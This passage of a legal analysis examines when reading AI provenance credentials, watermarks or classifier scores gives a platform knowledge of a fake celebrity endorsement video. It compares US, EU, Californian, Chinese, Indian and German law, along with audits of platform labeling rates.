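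*Quoine* was about mistakes in contracts and seems a poor guide to a platform's knowledge. It makes sense to look at the programmer's state of mind when deciding whether B2C2 set a trap, but a platform runs its software to learn things about individual files that its engineers don't know. It would be strange if the platform could label a clip based on those findings and then disclaim them in court. The EU's highest court seems to agree, since it held in the Google gambling case that an examination can give a platform knowledge whether people or machines carry it out. The platform's better argument is about what the machine found.

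### If looking creates knowledge

A rule that treats software's findings as the platform's knowledge would again raise the worry in *Zeran v. America Online* that platforms will stop looking if they become liable for what they find.

US law met this problem in the 1990s. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a bulletin board called Money Talk. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for defamation. In 1991 a court had ruled for CompuServe, a rival that did not review what others posted, comparing it to a library or newsstand. But in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had promised to control its boards. It had content guidelines, volunteer board leaders, and software that screened posts for offensive words. The service that had tried to moderate was worse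 off than the one that had not. (The accusation was not far-fetched. The firm's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to overrule that decision. The statute shields platforms from liability as publishers and separately protects good-faith removal of objectionable material. Where it applies, a platform therefore risks little by scanning uploads.

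*Doe v. Twitter* brings back some of the old problem, though only for the duty to report. That duty, which the ruling lets victims invoke, begins when a company has actual knowledge, and the plaintiffs did not claim that Twitter had to review the reports it received. A company that never opened such reports would therefore have a better defense than one that did. The judges might answer that they also allowed a claim over a badly designed reporting system to go forward. *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes both parts of the ruling.

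Copyright falls outside Section 230, but the judges in *Athos* refused to treat YouTube's moderation, recommendations and autoplay as the kind of control that can disqualify a platform from the copyright safe harbor.

In the EU, Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, the "good Samaritan" clause, protects platforms that look for illegal content, but only if they do so diligently and in good faith. Under recital 26, diligence includes acting proportionately, guarding against the removal of lawful content, and using automated tools reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible. A platform that bought an untested classifier and deleted whatever it flagged might not qualify.

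Under Article 7, a court can't conclude that a platform gave up its neutral role because it scanned, which was roughly Prodigy's problem, but the platform must still act on what it finds. The legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy's 2021 essay *The Good Samaritan that wasn't* made this criticism of the draft. A platform might respond by scanning less, or by deleting anything doubtful so that nobody can accuse it of having known. Apart from requiring diligence, Article 7 does little to discourage such deletion.

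The evidence on whether platforms avoid looking for infringement is thin and mixed. In the YouTube litigation, Viacom produced a 2005 email in which co-founder Chad Hurley proposed removing the link that let users flag videos as copyrighted, partly because flags might count as notice. On remand in 2013, the trial court held that YouTube did not lose the safe harbor by restricting its own monitoring. YouTube also benefits from requiring copyright owners to run its matching tools, because the owners then judge what infringes, although they do know more about their licenses.

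YouTube built Content ID although US copyright law did not require it to, and Google, Yahoo and Verizon all scanned for child sexual abuse images even though each find could create a duty to report. These companies had strong reasons besides the law, including their reputations, and the immunity for required reports makes the risk easier to accept. The examples suggest that fear of gaining legal knowledge does not always stop companies from looking, particularly when a statute protects them for acting on what they find. They don't show how a platform would behave if it faced the risk without those reasons or that protection.

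For the singer clip, the platform has more reason to read some parts of the credential than others. The minimum record reveals so little about unlawfulness that the platform risks almost nothing by reading it, and gains a label its viewers may want. Reading the optional record of the user's prompt is riskier, because it could contain something close to an admission. A cautious lawyer might advise the platform to extract the code identifying the clip's source for its labels and discard the prompt.

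## Signals that are stripped or never read

A lawyer who tells a platform to keep the source-type code and discard the user's prompt assumes that the platform reads the credential. In tests over the past year or so, large platforms often deleted the credential from AI-made files and posted many of the files without any label.

### What happens to marked files

The Washington Post ran the simplest test for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Its reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and checked that the file had a credential naming OpenAI. They posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The description called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

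One clip can't show how often this happens. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test that October and another in March 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded files from ten generators on September 21, 2026 and looked for labels a day later.

| Test | Uploads | Labeled as AI or synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
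| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, making 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

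Platforms have probably improved, but the table overstates how much. Instagram's 14% came from 105 images made with three companies' tools, while its 82% came from 17 files made with ten generators. In March, the result also depended on which device Indicator used for the upload.

Fifteen of the 17 September files carried at least one standard machine-readable signal, so missing marks don't explain most of the failures. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, yet both missed an OpenAI video that carried it. In March, YouTube had labeled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026). YouTube did label a video from the generator Luma that had only a visible watermark, so it evidently uses other methods too. It mentions an internal detection system but gives no details.

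Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts that were already online by searching for terms such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake", and checked 500 by hand. Platforms had labeled only a third of the deepfakes the researchers identified, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. We can't tell how many of these files had a readable signal when they were uploaded, so the one-third figure is better evidence of what viewers see than of how well platforms read credentials.

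They then downloaded their test posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the hidden watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read generally survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. A platform that strips the credential from the singer clip may therefore keep distributing a watermark it cannot decode.

A platform may read a provenance signal without showing users a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, that say they look for such signals. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but that "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed". If the singer clip has no label, the singer's lawyers would therefore ask for the platform's logs in discovery (the stage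 at which each side must hand over evidence). A platform that read the credential has the same information whether or not it displayed the result. The harder legal question is whether a platform that never looked for the credential had knowledge.

### Could ignoring credentials be willful blindness?

The Second Circuit held in the YouTube case that willful blindness can count as knowledge under the copyright safe harbor. The usual definition comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents without mentioning that it was a copy. The Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

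A platform that strips metadata from every upload usually won't satisfy either part. Platforms convert videos so that they play on different devices, and this can remove the credential. Deleting metadata also protects users, since a photo's metadata can reveal where somebody lives. More importantly, nobody at the platform has any belief about the singer clip.

Under the YouTube ruling, a platform doesn't have to look for fraudulent AI-made celebrity endorsements just because, as the plaintiff might argue, everybody knows that some exist.

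Suppose the platform's engineers had planned to read the prompts stored in credentials, and an executive told them not to because "we would have to act on what we found". That message is good evidence of a deliberate step to avoid knowledge. But it concerns prompts in general, and the Second Circuit framed willful blindness as a way to prove knowledge of specific infringements. A message about the particular uploader or clip would help the plaintiff much more.

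Proving willful blindness would also help the plaintiff only to a limited extent, because the doctrine lets a court treat the defendant as knowing only the fact it avoided. If the singer clip has only a minimum credential, a platform that refused to read it would be in the same position as one that read it. The doctrine could decide a case only if the unread record contained something much more damaging, such as a prompt asking for a fake endorsement that would fool people.

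In the EU, the plaintiff would rely on the diligent operator test. Van de Kerkhof argues that under this test, a platform may be negligent if it chooses not to use its tools. But if the platform left a minimum credential unread, a diligent operator would have learned no more from it than anyone else would.

### Standard technical measures

Stripping can also threaten the safe harbor without any finding about knowledge. Section 512(i) of the US copyright statute protects only platforms that accommodate "standard technical measures" and do not interfere with them. These are measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. They must also meet all of these conditions:

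- Copyright owners and service providers developed them by broad consensus, in an open, fair, voluntary, multi-industry process.
- They are available to anyone on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.
- They do not impose substantial costs on service providers or substantial burdens on their systems.

A platform that knew about one infringing video and left it up can lose its safe harbor protection for that video. But a platform that fails section 512(i) doesn't qualify for the safe harbor at all, which could expose it to liability for every infringing upload.

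Photographers have made this argument about ordinary photo metadata, which can record who took a picture and who owns it. CafePress, which prints customers' images on merchandise, used software that deleted the metadata from uploaded photos. In the Southern District of California's *Gardner v. Cafepress Inc. et al* (2014), the artist Steven Gardner argued that this interfered with a standard technical measure. CafePress answered that nobody had shown any broad consensus about storing copyright information this way, according to JD Supra's *CafePress Tchotchkes May Not Get Digital Millennium Copyright Act Protection*.

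Judge Gonzalo Curiel thought Gardner had enough evidence to take the issue to trial. He called metadata "an easy and economical way to attach copyright information to an image" (quoted in Burns the Attorney's *Hope on the Metadata Front*, 2014), but left the question of consensus open. In a brief filed that April, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2014) argued that metadata is not a standard technical measure and that uncertainty about it could encourage expensive lawsuits.

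Five years later, the platform fared better in the Second Circuit's *BWP Media USA Inc. v. Polyvore, Inc.* (2019). Polyvore let users "clip" pictures from other websites and arrange them into fashion collages. By the time of the lawsuit, it held 118 million images, and no employee looked at them before they appeared. BWP, which licenses celebrity photographs, found at least 79 of its own on the site and sued, arguing among other things that Polyvore had forfeited the safe harbor by removing metadata.

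BWP offered little evidence that stripping metadata disqualified Polyvore from the DMCA safe harbor. It questioned no witnesses under oath in seven months of discovery, and its main exhibit was its own lawyer's spreadsheet of 85 images that had lost their metadata on Polyvore. The three judges disagreed about much else and each wrote separately, but they jointly held that BWP had not proved this claim. They sent the case back because Polyvore's software might have made extra copies of the photos that no user had asked for.

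The ruling leaves room for a plaintiff with better evidence. C2PA has much of what BWP lacked, including a published specification and a membership that includes camera makers, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and TikTok. A plaintiff could argue that this is the multi-industry process Congress intended. The US Copyright Office reported in 2020 that no technology had yet qualified as a standard technical measure, so a ruling for the plaintiff would be new. The platform would answer that camera and technology companies do not represent copyright owners, and that reading, storing and re-signing credentials on billions of files is a substantial burden.

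The argument is weaker for the singer clip than for a news photograph. When a photographer signs a picture with a credential that names the owner, a copyright owner is using the standard to identify a work. The generator signed the singer clip to record that AI made it. If the soundtrack copies one of the singer's recordings, the credential doesn't identify that recording, and the recording's owner had no part in the credential. A court could find that C2PA is a standard technical measure when photographers use it to identify their work but not when generators use it to mark AI output.

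### Removing copyright management information

Section 1202 of the copyright statute prohibits the removal of copyright management information, such as the name of a work's owner. A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. A defendant violates section 1202(b) only if it removes the information intentionally and knows, or in a civil case has reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.

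The Ninth Circuit interpreted the second of these strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). CoreLogic sold software that estate agents used to put property photographs on shared listing services. When the software resized the pictures, it dropped their metadata, which sometimes included the photographer's name. Two photographers, Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel, sued.

The photographers argued that a picture without its metadata is easier to copy undetected. The judges thought this possibility exists whenever someone removes metadata, so if it were enough, the requirement about infringement would add nothing to the requirement of intentional removal. A plaintiff must show that the defendant was aware of the probable effect of its actions, for example through a past pattern of infringement after metadata was removed. The photographers had no such evidence, and they had not shown that they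 ever used metadata to find infringing copies.

A platform that automatically strips provenance data from every upload closely resembles CoreLogic. Section 1202 concerns copyright infringement, and a viewer's mistake about whether the singer really spoke isn't infringement, so the statute doesn't cover the fake endorsement. The singer's side might cite the published audits as a warning that stripping lets fakes circulate without labels, but those audits concern viewers who don't know that AI made a video, rather than infringement.

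The record on the singer clip also probably isn't copyright management information, since the minimum credential names no owner and gives no terms of use. The tool's name is the closest thing it has to an author's name, but US law does not treat an AI system as an author, and a video made entirely by AI may have no copyright to manage.

Part of a richer credential would fit the definition if a human editor signed the file as its creator or a picture agency included its license terms. The statute also covers identifying numbers, so a unique identifier might count if it led to a stored record containing an owner's name. A plaintiff who owned such a work would still need the evidence of intent that the photographers in *CoreLogic* lacked.

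### California from January 2027

California will soon restrict stripping without requiring any link to infringement. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies from January 1, 2027 to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms, and to stand-alone search engines, that had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amendment, AB 2713, on September 30, 2026, before the platform duties had begun. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a covered platform must do the following:

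1. It must detect whether any provenance data is "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" the content it distributes.
2. It must show users whether that data identifies the content as made or substantially altered by generative AI, or as captured by a device such as a camera. It must also name the AI system or device.
3. It must let users inspect the data, either on the platform, through a link, or as a download.

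The platform also may not "knowingly strip" system provenance data or digital signatures, to the extent that keeping them is technically feasible. System provenance data is information about a file's authenticity or the type of tool that made it, and it can't reasonably be traced to a particular user. The 2025 version covered files that people upload or that the platform distributes. The amendment added files that people download, where most of the signals had disappeared in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test.

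Copyright owners prompted some of the other changes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), they had privately worried that a right to download content with its provenance data would encourage piracy. Users may now download the data alone, in a format that is hard to attach to an unrelated file.

The amended law doesn't require platforms to act on data that follows no widely adopted standard. It therefore doesn't require them to use a classifier, and a platform could probably ignore a proprietary watermark that works with nothing else. But the words "otherwise associated with" could cover a standard watermark that links to a Content Credential stored online. If so, a platform could not avoid its duties just because the file lost its embedded copy of the credential before it arrived.

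The "knowingly" requirement should be easier to satisfy than it looks. The platform must detect the credential on the singer clip, and once it has, it can hardly deny knowing that its own conversion software will delete the credential. It would have to argue instead that keeping it was not technically feasible.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a single failure that lasted a year would cost $1.825 million. The law does not specify whether a faulty detector commits one violation a day or one for every file it misses. Counting by file would make a large platform's penalties far higher. Only the state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. According to CalMatters (2026), a companion law signed the same day kept these penalties and extended the duty to mark AI output to smaller publicly available generators.

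The platform provisions don't address whether reading provenance data gives a platform knowledge for the purposes of liability. California has limited power to settle the question because federal law sets the copyright safe harbor, and Section 230 will often block state claims against a platform over what its users post.

Credentials that a platform reads because state law requires it would still matter as evidence. A copyright plaintiff must show which facts the platform was aware of, and the federal test has no exception for facts that a state required it to collect. From January, a large platform will find it hard to deny knowing that AI made the singer clip if the clip arrived with a valid credential. If the platform says it never looked, it admits to a probable breach of California law. That breach alone does not establish that the platform knew, and any penalty would go to the government,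 not the singer.

The California rules also protect the part of the record that would help the singer least, because system provenance data includes the name of the tool but probably not the user's prompt. The amended law also does not require a platform to keep or display personal information, so a prompt that names the singer may fall outside the rules altogether. Following the cautious lawyer's advice to extract the source code and discard the prompt would probably remain lawful.

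Legal challenges have blocked two of California's laws on deceptive election content, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Requiring platforms to display a record that already exists seems easier to defend than requiring them to judge what is deceptive, but platforms could still object that the state is compelling them to speak.

### Article 35(1)(k) in the EU

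The EU's Digital Services Act takes a looser approach to the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their measures against systemic risks must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. One measure, described in Article 35(1)(k), is to ensure that a generated or manipulated image, audio or video is "distinguishable through prominent markings" if it appreciably resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. This measure also includes giving users an easy way to mark such content.

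Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this is not a direct legal duty, since a platform may choose other measures. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines do, however, recommend that platforms label deepfakes and keep the labels when people reshare them. A platform that did nothing about deepfakes would risk an enforcement case over its risk management, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It would not automatically be at fault for failing to label the singer clip.

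The wording is broader than "AI-generated". Rijsbosch and colleagues read it as covering realistic fakes made with any technique, including ordinary editing software and video-game footage. Content Credentials are therefore only one way to comply, and a platform relying on them alone would miss every fake made with a tool that doesn't sign its output.

Article 35(1)(k) does not specify whether a platform that marks a video has knowledge under Article 6. The "good Samaritan" clause in Article 7 partly answers this question, because it covers measures that a platform takes to comply with EU law as well as voluntary investigations. A platform therefore doesn't lose its exemption merely because it scans uploads to meet its Article 35 duties, but, as with a voluntary scan, it must still act on anything illegal it finds.

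The act may also create a paper trail. When platforms restrict content, they must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's statements between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and that Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of that content. Instagram therefore does sometimes classify specific posts as synthetic and act on them, though the statements don't show what made those posts objectionable. A plaintiff could use a statement about an earlier, similar fake as evidence of what the platform had recognized before.

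### China's three grades

Regulators outside the US and EU have been active too. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) coded 409 laws and policies on harmful online information and found that activity since 2023 has increasingly focused on platform systems, remedies for victims and provenance.

China's rules are the most detailed about how sure a platform must be. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with three other government bodies. Generators must put a machine-readable label in the file's metadata, and in many cases a visible label on the content. Platforms that distribute content must then check the metadata and sort what they find:

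| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| The metadata expressly identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated ("confirmed") |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares that AI made it | It may be AI-generated ("possible") |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI generation | It is suspected to be AI-generated ("suspected") |

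The platform must also write its own record into the file's metadata, including the grade, a name or code for the platform and a reference number. The accompanying national standard numbers the grades 1, 2 and 3. Some of these labels have reached Western platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues found metadata reading "AIGC" and "Label 1" in files from two Chinese generators, Kling AI and HappyHorse. Only one of seven uploads of Kling's files, a video on TikTok, was labeled.

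The grades are a sensible response to the reliability problem, because a platform with only a classifier score doesn't have to choose between saying nothing and asserting that a video is fake. They resemble the "apparent" and "unconfirmed" tags in *Lawshe*, but those tags expressed a reviewer's view of whether an image was illegal. A Chinese platform that writes "confirmed" into the singer clip's metadata is recording its certainty about the clip's origin, and it would give the bank's authorized advertisement the same grade.

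No provision in the measures treats a graded reading as knowledge of a violation. China's Civil Code governs that question, and it makes a platform share liability if the platform knows or should know that a user is violating someone's rights and fails to take necessary measures. The Supreme People's Court has told judges to consider, among other factors, how obvious the violation is, what the platform can technically do to prevent it, and whether its systems recommended or ranked the content. A platform that had graded the clip as confirmed could no longer claim that it thought the footage was genuine, so the reading could count against it under the "should know" test. The reading would be only one factor, and the singer would still have to show why the lack of permission was apparent.

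### India's 2026 rules

India has come closest to linking a platform's safe harbor to its reading of these signals. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects platforms that exercise due diligence, unless they gain "actual knowledge" of unlawful material and don't remove it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court of India interpreted actual knowledge to mean a court order or a government notification. A detector's output is neither, so even a perfect reading of the singer clip would not end the platform's protection under the actual-knowledge rule.

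Amendments to the country's intermediary rules, in force since February 20, 2026, use the due diligence condition instead. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual content that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real and is likely to pass for a real person or event. Routine editing in good faith is excluded. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India have to take these steps:

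1. Before publication, they require the uploader to declare whether the content is synthetic.
2. They use appropriate technical measures to check the declaration.
3. If the declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic, they display a prominent label.

An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped this.

A proviso deems a platform to have failed in due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that violates the rules. The platform can then lose its protection under Section 79. Suppose the uploader of the singer clip declares that it is real footage, the platform's software reads a valid credential that contradicts this, and the clip goes up without a label. That reading, which the law requires, would be strong evidence that the platform knowingly failed to act. The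 proviso doesn't define "knowingly", so it is unclear whether a reading by software alone is enough.

If the platform adds the label, it has met this particular duty, and reading the credential doesn't establish that it knew the endorsement was unauthorized. The rules separately require platforms to act quickly when they become aware, including on their own, of synthetic content that breaks the rules, and they prohibit users from impersonating other people. A plaintiff could combine these two provisions and argue that the credential made the platform aware of an impersonation, but a licensed performance would produce the same reading.

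Indian platforms gain little by not reading the signal. The rules require them to take reasonable and proportionate technical measures to verify declarations, so a platform that ignored a standard credential could fail in due diligence even if it knew nothing about the clip. The rules may lead platforms to remove too much. The government cut the time for obeying a court order or official removal notice from 36 hours to three, and platforms keep the safe harbor when they remove synthetic content in compliance with the rules. A platform unsure whether the singer had agreed would find it safer to delete the clip than to label it.

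## What changes once someone complains

Suppose the singer now finds the clip and complains. The platform can learn from the complaint that the singer did not agree to the video, which is the one fact that no minimum credential contains. What the platform must do next depends on which law the singer uses and what the complaint contains.

### A US copyright notice

If the clip's soundtrack copies a recording, the recording's owner can send a notice under section 512(c)(3) of the copyright statute. It needs six things:

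1. a physical or electronic signature of the owner or someone acting for the owner
2. the copyrighted work
3. the infringing material, with enough information to find it
4. contact details
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner

If a notice has items 2 to 4 but lacks some of the others, the platform has to contact the sender promptly or otherwise help fix the notice. If the platform ignores it, a court may still count the incomplete notice as evidence of knowledge.

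To keep the safe harbor, a platform that receives a proper notice must promptly remove the material *claimed* to be infringing, even if it honestly doubts the claim. Knowledge therefore matters much less in US copyright law once a proper notice has arrived, although the copyright owner would still need a claim that survives *Cox*.

The singer may not be able to send this notice, because record labels own many recordings. If the clip contains no copied music, the singer has no work to name under item 2, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages. The minimum credential doesn't help with any of the six items. US federal law has no comparable notice for the fake endorsement, so the singer must rely on state law, subject to Section 230, or on the platform's own privacy rules.

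### A notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act

In the EU, the singer can complain about the endorsement itself. Article 16 requires every host to accept electronic notices and to make it easy to include a substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal, the content's exact location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith.

Under Article 16(3), a notice gives the host actual knowledge or awareness of an item if it lets a diligent host identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". An EU host that receives a vague complaint may therefore leave the clip up and keep its exemption from liability. A US platform that receives a formally correct copyright notice must take the clip down to keep its exemption.

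A message reading "this is fake, take it down" would probably fail the test. A much better notice, which any moderator could understand without a lawyer, would include the singer's signed statement that they never recorded or licensed the video, a link to their public denial, and a regulator's warning about the investment.

In Germany, a Munich regional court held in *Beschluss v. 03.07.2025* (LG München I, 2025) that a host is liable for a continuing violation of someone's personality rights if it learns of the violation and does not remove the content within a reasonable time. The court treats a host as having knowledge if it replies that it has reviewed the content and found no violation. In a case about a fake profile, *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (OLG München, 2026), Munich's higher regional court held that a social media company can still have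 a duty to act under the Digital Services Act after a suitable complaint.

Suppose the uploader answers that the singer did agree. In a 2011 case about a blog, Germany's Federal Court of Justice described a procedure that suits this dispute well:

1. The host forwards the complaint to the person who posted the content.
2. If that person does not answer in a reasonable time, the host treats the complaint as justified and deletes the content.
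3. If the person gives a substantial answer that raises doubts, the host passes it on and asks the complainant for evidence.
4. The host deletes the content if the evidence then shows a violation.

The fraudster who made the singer clip would probably not respond at step 2, while the advertising agency behind the bank's authorized video would send a copy of the contract. The procedure therefore gives the platform evidence about permission, which software can't read from the file.

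### What an origin signal adds to the complaint

An uploader has three main defenses: the clip is real footage, the singer licensed it, or the law allows it without permission, for example as parody. A valid credential refutes only the first.

Once someone complains, a credential may also add less than one would expect. In the earlier example, the chance that the clip was unauthorized was 70% with a perfect credential and 63% with a classifier score of 90%. Suppose, for illustration, that people complain about 40% of the unauthorized clips that show them and 1% of the authorized ones. A complaint then raises the chance to 98.9% with the credential and 98.6% with the classifier, which narrows the gap from 7 percentage points to 0.3.

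The credential matters more when the two sides contradict each other, for instance if the uploader insists that the singer recorded the endorsement and now regrets it. It can also protect an honest uploader. If a celebrity embarrassed by a genuine video complains that it is a deepfake, a trustworthy credential from the camera would give the platform a good reason to reject the complaint.

If the platform has stripped the credential, the singer could still download the clip, check it for a surviving watermark with Google's or OpenAI's tool, and attach the result to the complaint. Once California's new duties apply in January, the singer could also inspect the provenance data on large platforms.

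### Finding the other copies

Fraudsters repost their videos, but a US copyright notice covers only the files whose locations it gives. The Eleventh Circuit has held that a platform does not gain knowledge when its software matches further copies, unless it receives another notice.

EU courts can order a platform to remove more than the post someone complained about. *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019) concerned a Facebook comment about an Austrian politician that Austrian courts had found defamatory. The CJEU held that a court may order a host to remove identical content, whoever uploaded it. The order may also cover equivalent content, which conveys essentially the same message, but it must be specific enough for the host to find that content with automated tools, without making an independent assessment. EU law does not prevent such an order from applying worldwide.

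That ruling was about court orders, so it did not decide whether a complaint is enough to create the duty. According to Matheson, the CJEU confirmed in its 2026 *Coyote System* ruling that automatically blocking content already identified as illegal, or equivalent content, is not general monitoring.

The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt took the further step on March 4, 2025, in the case of the television doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen. Somebody had used AI to make a video that appeared to show him advertising a weight-loss product. According to heise, Meta removed the video after a notice but deleted an almost identical one only after he complained again. The lower court had refused him an order in November 2024.

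The appeal judges held that once someone has notified, warned or sued a host about a violation, the host must itself find and delete other posts with the same meaning. SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented von Hirschhausen, lists what the court counted as the same:

- identical text and images
- a different resolution, size, crop, color filter or frame
- changed typographic characters
- added elements such as captions, if they do not alter the overall meaning

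The firm has an interest in describing its win broadly, but *Host provider must block deepfake video*, by MTR Legal, another German firm, reports the same core holding, that equivalent posts require no further notice. The decision came in urgent proceedings and Meta could not appeal it, though courts elsewhere in Germany may disagree.

The Frankfurt court had already developed this approach in a 2024 case about a meme that attributed an invented quotation to a German politician. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024) discusses whether a platform can reasonably have people review individual posts for this purpose. Such review fits awkwardly with the CJEU's ruling in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, because a person who decides whether a new caption changes the meaning is arguably making an independent assessment.

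Fingerprints that tolerate small changes should catch most of the variations on the Frankfurt list. A watermark with an identification number can link a cropped or captioned copy of the singer clip to the original generated file. A source code or watermark that shows only that AI made the file can't identify copies, because the generator puts the same one on everything it makes.

A person still has to look at some of the matches, since a copy with "this is a scam" written across it contains the same pictures. The fraudster can also generate a new clip with a different script. That clip wouldn't match any fingerprint and probably isn't "identical in meaning" either, so the singer would have to complain again.

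### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is the only US federal takedown law that covers synthetic images of people, and it applies only to intimate images, so it doesn't cover the singer clip. If the same user had generated a sexual video of the singer, the singer could use its notice procedure.

A removal request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. It does not have to be made under penalty of perjury. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

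The word "known" is ambiguous, because a platform may not know of a copy until it searches. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) also describes "reasonable efforts" as unclear. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces these provisions, reads them fairly strictly. According to its guide for businesses, victims do not need to report duplicates, and platforms must find and remove them within the same 48 hours. But the FTC only suggests that platforms "consider" using fingerprints to stop the image from reappearing.

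An origin signal hardly matters here, because the removal procedure covers real images as well as fakes. It could matter if a court read the removal provisions as covering only authentic images, since a platform could then cite a fake image's origin signal as a reason to refuse removal. The possible basis for this narrow reading is that the act's criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only the first, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out. The narrow reading seems weaker, because the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC's guide includes AI-made images.

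Enforcement began on May 19, 2026, when the FTC (2026) opened a complaints website. It had already reminded 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. It later sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexual image. The FTC warned them of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, though its template for the letters includes a disclaimer that they are not a formal determination that a company broke the law. On September 23, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the agency was still inviting victims to report platforms. It doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine under the removal provisions yet.

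### The NO FAKES bill

The proposed Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would cover the singer clip. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026, although some senators worried about its effect on lawful speech, according to Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. In late August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed its June 24 placement on the Senate calendar as the last action. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

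The bill would give everyone a federal property right over "digital replicas" of their voice and likeness, meaning highly realistic computer-generated representations of a person who did not perform. The bill would also count as intellectual property law under Section 230, which would settle the courts' disagreement for this right.

Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a platform that hosts user uploads can be liable only if it has received a valid notice or a court order, or has willfully avoided receiving one. This is narrower than the account given by Donaldson and the bill's sponsors, who say that a platform would be liable if it knows a replica is unauthorized. Someone who isn't an online service can be liable on actual knowledge alone. So even if an employee had watched the singer clip, read the credential and the prompt, and concluded that the clip was a fraud, the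 platform would have no obligation under this law until the singer complained.

After a valid notice, a user-upload platform would have to do two things to stay in the bill's safe harbor:

- It removes the clip as soon as is technologically and practically feasible.
- It also removes every other public copy that matches the clip's "digital fingerprint" and that somebody uploaded after the platform processed the notice.

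The platform chooses the fingerprinting method, but a false match must be practically impossible, which favors exact matching. A cropped copy might therefore stay up. A copy that was already online would also stay up unless the singer reported it too. In that respect, the duty to find copies is weaker than the TAKE IT DOWN Act's, but it covers future uploads, which that act doesn't clearly do.

An origin signal would become useful once the notice arrived. A platform that reasonably believed the clip was not a digital replica would owe only the singer's actual losses, but it would find that belief hard to claim if its own software had read "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Without that belief, it would owe at least $25,000 if it had made a good-faith effort to comply with the bill's procedures, and up to $750,000 if it had not. Showing viewers an "AI-generated" label would not be a defense.

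### Wrong notices

The main objection to all these systems is the one the judges raised in *Zeran*, that platforms will delete lawful speech to be safe.

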